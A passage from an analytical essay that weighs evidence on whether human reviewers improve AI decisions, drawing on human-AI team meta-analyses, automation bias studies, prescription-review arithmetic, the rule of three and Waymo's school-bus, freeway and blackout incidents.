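Counting mistakes also ignores how much harm each one does. If an error the reviewer fixes would have done harm S_f on average, and an error the reviewer adds does harm S_a, review helps when e·r·S_f > (1 − e)·w·S_a. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 10,000 requests, and a doctor fixes 50 of these but wrongly overturns 99 correct answers. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 149. If the fixed mistakes were dangerous renewals that would have cost $5,000 each on average, and the added ones are unnecessary appointments at $200 each, review prevents $250,000 of harm and causes about $20,000. The difference is enough to pay for the doctors.

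Review can also do more harm than the raw error count suggests, if doctors mostly catch trivial slips and some of the patients they wrongly refuse go weeks without tablets. A clinic that cites severity as a reason to keep its doctors needs to record how serious the system's and the doctors' errors were, as well as how many each made.

### What experiments on human-AI pairs found

The main evidence for the second claim comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The results below use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the pair did better.

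| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI help, but when the AI was better than they were, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who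 are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These results support Emanuel and colleagues, with some qualifications. The experiments predate most research on large language models, and many used students or online workers. The results varied widely between studies. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two did better is also slightly biased against the pair, because the better score is often partly luck. That bias probably doesn't explain a loss as large as 0.54, because the same method showed a clear gain for pairs when the person was better.

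Studies of clinicians have found broadly similar results. The *JAMA* essay cites Liu and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

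By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams. The two findings are compatible, because a study can report a benefit when the team beats the clinician, even if the AI alone would have beaten the team. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

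Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in their reply to Wachter, emphasize Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits, which avoids the problem of simulated cases. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the essay's view, although the study compared recommendations, not patients' later health. The physicians also may not have read the AI's advice, so the result may reflect how the clinic presented that advice more than what a careful reviewer could do.

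Some of the most informative experiments come from radiology, because they help explain what happens to the expected benefit of combining human and AI judgment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied what information professional radiologists could see. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing information about the patient that the AI did not have did.

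Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose both readings rest on the same shadow on an X-ray, which raises the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 60%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and arrives at 69% instead of 60%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Their August 2026 revision reports the same two mistakes.

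### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers r by leading reviewers to accept the AI's wrong answers, and algorithm aversion raises w by leading them to reject its right ones.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. Inexperienced readers dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. If these scores on the misleading cases stand in for r, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects, then very experienced readers would improve an AI with a 5% error rate only if they spoiled less than about 2.4% of its correct answers.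 For inexperienced readers, the limit would be about 1%.

People may also defer too readily to advice of any kind. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Bad advice lowered accuracy under either label. This suggests that replacing the software with a colleague's opinion wouldn't remove the problem.

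r may also fall as AI improves. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. A reviewer who has seen many correct answers has little reason to check the next one carefully. A better AI can therefore make the reviewer worse while also making the inequality harder to satisfy. Deskilling would lower r further.

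Algorithm aversion often starts with a visible mistake. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which a few visible errors lowered people's trust by more than the evidence justified, even when the algorithm outperformed them. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues claim that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

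"Aversion" may be a misleading word for some of this underuse of AI predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment and less because they distrusted the AI. Telling a doctor how accurate the software is might then do little good, because the doctor would still overrate their own judgment.

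The same people also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so one reviewer can have both problems, which makes training difficult. Telling doctors to be more sceptical will probably raise both r and w, and telling them to trust the software will lower both. Neither instruction helps them tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, which a reviewer has to do.

### Reviewing every case and receiving only some

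In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to sign-off. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that reviewers do harm therefore comes mostly from setups where they review every case. Under deferral, a larger share of the cases a reviewer sees contain errors, so the reviewer has more chances to correct the system and fewer to spoil a correct answer.

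The prescription service's software gets 1% of routine requests, 6% of awkward ones and 30% of hard ones wrong. Suppose a doctor who sees the software's answer fixes half of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers.

| Requests | Software's mistakes | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Mistakes after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 routine | 90 | 45 | 267 | 312 |
| 800 awkward | 48 | 24 | 23 | 47 |
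| 200 hard | 60 | 30 | 4 | 34 |

Under sign-off, where the doctor reviews every request, the total rises from 198 mistakes to 393. Under deferral, where the same doctor with the same habits reviews only the awkward and hard requests, it falls from 198 to 171. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the 200 hard requests.

The fact-checking experiment supports this division of labour. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Giving people the AI's predictions added almost nothing beyond this selective automation. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports a similar proposal from Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, who want radiologists and AI to take different work instead of reading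 the same images together. Topol therefore shares some of Emanuel's doubts about joint review, though he thinks the superiority of AI is unproven.

Deferral only works if the person who receives the case answers correctly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features. They say such cars still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But Waymo's cars also send questions to people, and a person answered one incorrectly in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026.

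*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in which a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

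The car had stopped, as the law required, and its uncertainty triggered a request for human help, as a deferral rule should. The human's answer then led the car to commit a violation. When the NTSB published the account in March, it had not determined why.

The incident doesn't show that the cars did better without people, though. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses that school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, and in December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles to update the software. We also can't estimate remote assistants' error rate from one incident, because their correct answers don't lead to investigations.

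The incident does show why a deferral system should consider severity both when deciding whether to ask a human and when deciding whether to act on the answer. A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Waymo could require two people to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again. If each assistant wrongly says "no" 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both would do so once in 10,000 cases. But a poor camera view may mislead both of them, and the second opinion would then add much less.

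### How far the chess comparison goes

Medical Economics also presents the history of computer chess as a possible future for medicine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers.

These dates support the long-run forecast but count against the simple version of the argument, in which adding a person starts to hurt as soon as the machine is better. If computers overtook the best human-computer teams only by 2017, there was a period when a computer could beat any person but a good team could still beat the computer. If medicine followed the same course, doctors could keep improving AI's results for years after it overtook them.

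Chess also suits machines better than medicine does, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees who won. A doctor may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, and may not find out for years whether a decision was right. The radiology experiment found that this kind of extra information was what improved radiologists' performance. The comparison with chess therefore fits best where the person and the machine have the same information and someone can later check the answer, such as reading a scan when a biopsy will follow.

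Emanuel and Baker-Butler can answer that software will collect the missing information itself, as AMIE and the system in Zeltzer's study already do by questioning patients. To the extent that this works, medicine becomes more like chess, where the software has all the information about the position.

### Better interfaces, separate opinions and questions of preference

Researchers have spent years on the obvious improvements to human review, such as showing the reviewer how confident the AI is or explaining its answer. Neither made a significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, although defenders of human review often blame the losses on bad design. Nalisnick and colleagues describe user studies in which better-calibrated confidence scores did not help people more, and one in which people did better when the scores were distorted. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that,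 apart from trivial rules, no fixed way of combining two well-calibrated forecasts guarantees a result at least as good as the worse of the two.

A more promising idea, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is to calibrate the AI's confidence scores separately for cases where the reviewer feels sure and cases where they don't, since the reviewer may know something the AI doesn't. The timing of advice may matter too. In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one assessed the case and then passed it to the other. Better design could well help, but its supporters still need to show that it lets people improve the results of an AI that already outperforms them.

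Another approach is to have the person and the AI give separate opinions, without the person seeing the AI's answer, and combine them with a formula. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This is the clearest evidence that people can add something to good AI, though it comes from written cases. The best results also came from groups with several people, so a hospital that copied them would need more doctors for each case.

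The person's vote can also change the combined answer only for as long as the software remains unsure enough. Suppose there are two possible answers, renew or refuse, and a doctor is right 80% of the time whichever is correct. The software is 70% confident that the answer is "renew", and the doctor says "refuse". The software's odds are 7 to 3 in favour of renewing, and the doctor's answer divides them by four (80% over 20%). The chance that "renew" is right falls to 37%, so the combined answer is "refuse". If the software had been 90% confident, the chance would have fallen only to 69%, and the combined answer would still have been "renew".

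In this example, the doctor can change the result only when the software's confidence is below the doctor's own accuracy, which is also when the deferral rule would hand over the case if the doctor's time cost nothing. The formula also assumes that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictions, so the combined forecast becomes less calibrated. Separate opinions protect good answers from a careless reviewer, but the person still decides a smaller share of cases as the software improves.

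Some decisions have no agreed right answer. A higher dose of a blood-pressure drug might lower an elderly patient's risk of a stroke but make them dizzy, and two well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently. The override inequality doesn't apply to such a choice, because there is no correct answer for the doctor to overturn. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, made a related point when he asked Owens whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. UVA Research News reports that Parsons and Rodman also hold that a doctor must take responsibility for the treatment decision.

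This reply identifies a gap in the evidence, since most of the experiments used questions with right answers. But it supports having a human reviewer less than it seems to, because the preference that matters is the patient's, and a patient can tell software that dizziness is worse than a small extra risk of a stroke. A doctor may be better at helping the patient work out what they want, but researchers would have to test that, because diagnostic scores don't measure it.

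Open-ended work such as writing is a partial exception to the pattern of losses. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, human-AI pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved choosing among fixed options. On the creative tasks, pairs beat the better of person and AI by 0.19 standard deviations, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. Writing a patient's notes is also open-ended, but the notes contain facts that can be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that language models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation while factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. A person or a system has to check those facts, and the override inequality applies to either.

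## Rare and unfamiliar cases

In the prescription example, nearly all the benefit of a human reviewer came from 200 hard requests out of 10,000. People who expect experts to keep their role often make the same point about "edge cases", but the phrase covers three different things, and humans don't have the same advantage on each.

Some edge cases are rare but known. Drivers seldom meet a school bus with its stop arms out, but every driver's manual covers it, and engineers can write a rule for it or collect a thousand examples. People have no natural advantage with these cases. A doctor may treat a particular kidney disorder twice in a career and only half remember how it changes the dose, while software can look up the adjustment every time. If software does worse than doctors on these patients, the likely cause is that it was given too few examples, which its makers can fix.

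Other cases are new, unlike anything the people who built or tested the system had seen. People have usually handled these better because they can work out what to do from a rule's purpose. A driver who sees traffic cones in an unfamiliar pattern can guess that workers are behind them. This advantage comes from broad knowledge of the world, which a machine could also have. Software trained only on driving data lacks most of that knowledge, but a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about roadworks.

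The phrase can also mean a rare case in which a mistake does severe harm, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. The severity of the harm doesn't make a human driver more skilled, and a machine, which doesn't get distracted, may well brake sooner. Under the cost rule, high stakes justify paying for a person with even a small advantage over the machine, but not for a person with none.

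How rare a case is also depends on how much driving or prescribing one has done. Waymo points out that its fleet, which drives millions of miles a week, regularly encounters pedestrians appearing suddenly from behind parked cars. Most drivers will never encounter an event that happens once in ten million miles, but Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times by June 2026.

### How a small tail can cause most of the errors

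Suppose the prescription software improves until it gets only 0.1% of ordinary requests wrong. Ordinary requests make up 98% of the total. On the other 2%, the software is still wrong 20% of the time.

| | Requests | Error rate | Mistakes | Share of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 0.1% | 9.8 | 20% |
| Tail | 200 | 20% | 40 | 80% |

This software is right 99.5% of the time, but rare requests, which make up one in fifty, account for four fifths of its mistakes. Eliminating every mistake on ordinary requests would remove only a fifth of the total, while halving the error rate on rare requests would remove two fifths.

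If doctors get 5% of the tail requests wrong, sending all 200 to them would cut total mistakes from about 50 to about 20. But if the software recognises only half of the tail requests, the total would fall only to about 35.

Developers tend to fix common cases first because they have the most data on those. As a system improves, rare cases therefore usually make up a growing share of its mistakes, even if it gets no worse at handling them. A doctor who sees only the cases that go wrong may think poorly of software that is right 99.5% of the time.

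Engineers can also improve the system more easily if the 200 tail requests resemble each other. If half of them come from patients with the same disorder, engineers can work on how the system handles that disorder, but if all 200 are unrelated, each fix helps only one patient.

### The rule of three

Low error rates are hard to demonstrate. Suppose the clinic tests its software on n requests and sees no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is p, and the requests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

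> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate of dangerous mistakes were higher than 3/n, a run of n requests without one would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 requests without a dangerous mistake, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it needs three million such requests. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

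The bound applies to the average error rate over all requests, so it is much weaker for any one rare kind of request. If a disorder turns up once in 10,000 requests, three million requests include about 300 patients who have it. Even if the software makes no errors in all three million, the bound on its error rate for those patients is no tighter than about 1%. A regulator that lets a company stop human review after 300 error-free prescriptions has probably not seen the software handle even one such patient.

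*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is the classic statement of this problem for driving. It starts from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone (3 divided by the death rate) to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

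That is the best case, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because their deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study, because people report about 77 per 100 million miles, so around four million miles without an injury would be enough.

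Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million by June 2026, but only about three deaths would be expected over that distance at the 2013 national rate. So Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes.

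### When earlier evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes that every trial involves the same system under the same conditions, and that the future will be like the trials. A million miles without a failure on city streets provide almost no direct evidence about freeways. Failures can also come in clusters, as when the San Francisco blackout affected many Waymo cars at once. When they do, a million miles provide less evidence than a million independent trials would.

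A new version of the software raises a similar problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) says that a test of a language model service covers the model's weights, its instructions, and the retrieval, filters, caching and routing around it. A change to any of these can invalidate part of the evidence. The paper recommends that every reliability claim name the version it applies to and the changes that should trigger a new assessment.

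Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if Waymo cars' trouble with school buses was new in autumn 2025, then the miles they had already driven were evidence about different software and did not predict it. Waymo's published comparison pools data from all its software releases. The company replies that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to compare, and that it tests each release separately before using it.

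Taken literally, the objection would reset n to zero with every update, which goes too far because a developer usually knows a good deal about a new version before it goes on the road. A message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but that the calculation is still useful for checking whether a safety claim would hold even in the best conditions. Its author and colleagues preferred to ask how much the driving adds to what a developer could already claim, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does.

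Suppose a developer has good reason to be 80% sure that a new version fails once in a million trips, and thinks the rate is otherwise ten in a million. After 300,000 clean trips, the developer can be about 98% sure of the lower rate. Under the rule of three, supporting that rate would take three million clean trips. But a sceptic who started 20% sure would be only 79% sure after the same 300,000 trips, so the result depends heavily on whether the initial confidence was justified.

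A driving examiner can pass a new driver after half an hour because millions of earlier drivers have shown what people who pass the test can usually do. Human experts benefit from the same kind of prior evidence, but nobody has comparable experience with newly released software.

### Waymo's crash record and California's freeway ban

In the 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent. The company adjusted the human figure for where in each city its cars drive, and counted its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

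These are Waymo's calculations, but they use crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can repeat them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles and stated its conclusion in the title, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Outside analysts' main reservations are that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026).

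On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over 13 such incidents, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports. According to the federal safety regulator, as summarised by The American Bazaar (2026), the cars had either failed to detect closure signs or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

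The fix did not prevent 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars drove into the same closure on November 5. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy.

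The crash record and the ban are compatible because they measure different things.

| | Crash record | Freeway ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | Surface streets | Freeways |
| What counts | Crashes that injure someone | Dangerous behaviour, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Standard | Human drivers in the same areas | Reliable detection of roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards |
| Period | All driverless miles up to June 2026 | Mainly autumn 2026, after an earlier fix |

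Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so none of them would count as an injury crash even if the comparison included freeways. Even if all 11 had injured someone, adding them to Waymo's total would have changed the reduction only from 82% to 81%, so a regulator responsible for construction workers can't rely on that figure.

The incidents show that the cars had a recurring fault in a rare but known situation, and that one round of repairs did not fix it. The ban does not show that human drivers are safer on freeways, or even that they handle roadworks better, because it provides no comparison with people, who also drive into roadworks.

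Deferring to a remote assistant offers little protection against this kind of confident mistake, because a car that has missed a closure sign has no reason to ask for help. Waymo's remedy for now has been to take its driverless cars off freeways entirely. Human drivers cover those miles instead, and Waymo tests on freeways only with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

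Waymo's record comes from a specialised system. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for similar weaknesses in general-purpose models. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

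The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. The researchers estimated that, given four tries at each of the four questions in a group, the same models would get all 16 tries right 86% of the time on average. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all 16 right 92.4% of the time. If its errors had occurred at random, the second figure would have been only about 70%, so most of them must have fallen repeatedly on the same few questions. For weaker models, more of the shortfall came from answers that varied between tries.

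Asking a model the same question twice can expose a random error, and disagreement between the answers is a natural signal to defer to a person. A model that gets the question wrong every time may give no such signal.

When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tries only one version of a case can easily miss the version that fails. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. A second AI model would be a poor substitute for a human checker there, because it would probably make a mistake too.

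Kelly and colleagues also had four people try one question from each group, and they were right 91% of the time. The choice of questions favoured people, because the researchers kept only those that at least three of the four had solved and that some earlier model had failed. The five best models still scored higher on single tries than the average person. No one tested whether people could be right 16 times in a row.

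People and models made different kinds of mistakes. In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers chose the final set, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest tasks. A person and a model need such differences to do better together than either would alone, and this pattern suggests that a person helps a model more by checking how it reads images than by checking its logic.

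In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a change to a familiar question, such as one altered condition in a well-known riddle, and answered the original version. A doctor who has renewed the same prescription many times can make the same mistake.

### The argument that the tail never ends

People who expect experts to remain often argue that the world will never stop producing strange cases, such as new drugs, new road layouts and new frauds. They say that no test can include every kind and that each repair deals with only one. Waymo's recent history fits this argument, with separate recalls for flooded roads, school buses, construction zones and police hand signals. Repairs can also fail. Most of the school bus violations in a federal inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed its fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,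 Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Some car makers train a single network to drive from examples, turning camera images into steering. Koopman expects such a network to have particular difficulty with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a bus means something quite different from one on a post, and the training data contains far fewer signs on buses.

Others reply that a rare case stops being unfamiliar once someone has encountered it. A human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving, while a company that records one and retrains its software improves every car in its fleet. For example, Waymo's hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it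 filed the recall.

Supporters of this reply also expect general models to cope better with new cases than narrow ones, since a general model may know what a road closure is for even if it has never seen that kind of barrier. *Humanity's First Exam* gives this some support. It used new questions, none of which were released in advance, and all were finished before 16 of the 18 models were released. The best models still answered nearly all of them. Successive versions also improved quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 would have got all 16 tries right in 50% of groups, and Fable 5.2 in 74%. But the exam tests ordinary skills on new questions, which is easier than coping with a new kind of situation, and it includes no narrow models for comparison.

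An endless tail of rare cases also isn't enough to show that AI systems will always need human experts. There can be infinitely many kinds of rare case even if a clinic eventually meets a new one only every few years. If new kinds do keep appearing often, people still have to handle them better than the machine does, and the machine has to detect them in time to hand over. The construction zones suggest that timely detection may be the hardest of these conditions to meet.

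People don't handle rare cases especially well either. When the Waymo car drove past the school bus in Austin, so did five other vehicles. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a model by Kalra and Groves in which putting driverless cars on the road when they are just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. A reader of Koopman's article put the same challenge to him, asking whether it is worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they are so much safer overall that far fewer people die.

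Lower total risk may well justify using self-driving cars, but it is a weaker argument for removing people, because a company could keep the gain on ordinary roads and still pay someone to deal with the cases where its cars do worse. The cars also shift risk between groups, so that a road worker behind the cones faces more danger while someone on a city street faces less. That may be unfair even if the total risk falls.

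### What data would decide it

A company can measure whether unfamiliar kinds of cases are running out. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has met before. It is roughly the number of kinds that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of cases so far.

Suppose that after a million requests, the clinic's log contains 200 kinds of problem that have each come up only once. About one in 5,000 of the next requests will then be of a new kind. If the log still has 200 such kinds after ten million requests, the rate has dropped to one in 50,000 and the tail is thinning out. If it has 2,000, the rate is still one in 5,000, and those who call the tail endless are right for practical purposes. This test is weak because somebody has to decide what counts as a new kind, and a company that wants to remove its doctors has a reason to define the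 kinds broadly.

Companies could also publish how often problems return after an announced fix. If rare cases do become training data, the same fault should rarely return, and repairs should not cause new faults elsewhere. Waymo's construction-zone incidents are evidence against the reply here, but the company's hand-signal update may support it if the problem does not return.

Neither measure shows whether people are needed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same rare cases to experts and to the system, without telling the experts the cases were unusual, and compare the results. They would also have to record how often the system asked for help unprompted. If the system notices 90% of new cases and experts handle them much better, that is a strong argument for keeping experts available. If it notices only 10%, most of the experts' skill goes unused, and the money spent on them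 might do more good if spent on detection.

Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly and how often human drivers enter the same lanes. Koopman has made such a comparison for school buses, and estimates that Waymo's cars broke the rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers only one situation, but it addresses whether people do better on a rare case far more directly than a crash average or a list of incidents does.

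## Keeping people ready to take over

Even if an expert would handle a rare case better than the machine, and the machine detects the case, a handover works only if someone is available and still able to do the task. As automation makes handovers rarer, a company has less reason to pay people to wait for them, and those who do wait get less practice.

### Waymo's remote assistants

When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent gives advice, which the car's software can use or reject. Agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

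These figures don't show how often the cars need help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could give 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week at the time, so the agents could handle up to one question every three miles. The real rate is probably much lower, but all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

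According to the report, the agents may also lack the right knowledge. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that its software can reject bad advice, but this is only partly reassuring, since a car in Austin acted on a wrong answer about a school bus.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits at the junction for the answer.

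Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

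Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving it. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the effect of slow answers. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

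According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. So the blackout overloaded a second group of Waymo's standby staff. It also brought the city's dispatchers about 40% more emergency calls than usual, just when Waymo needed firefighters and police to move some of its cars. The agency concedes that its records can't fully separate the harm the cars did from the harm the blackout did.

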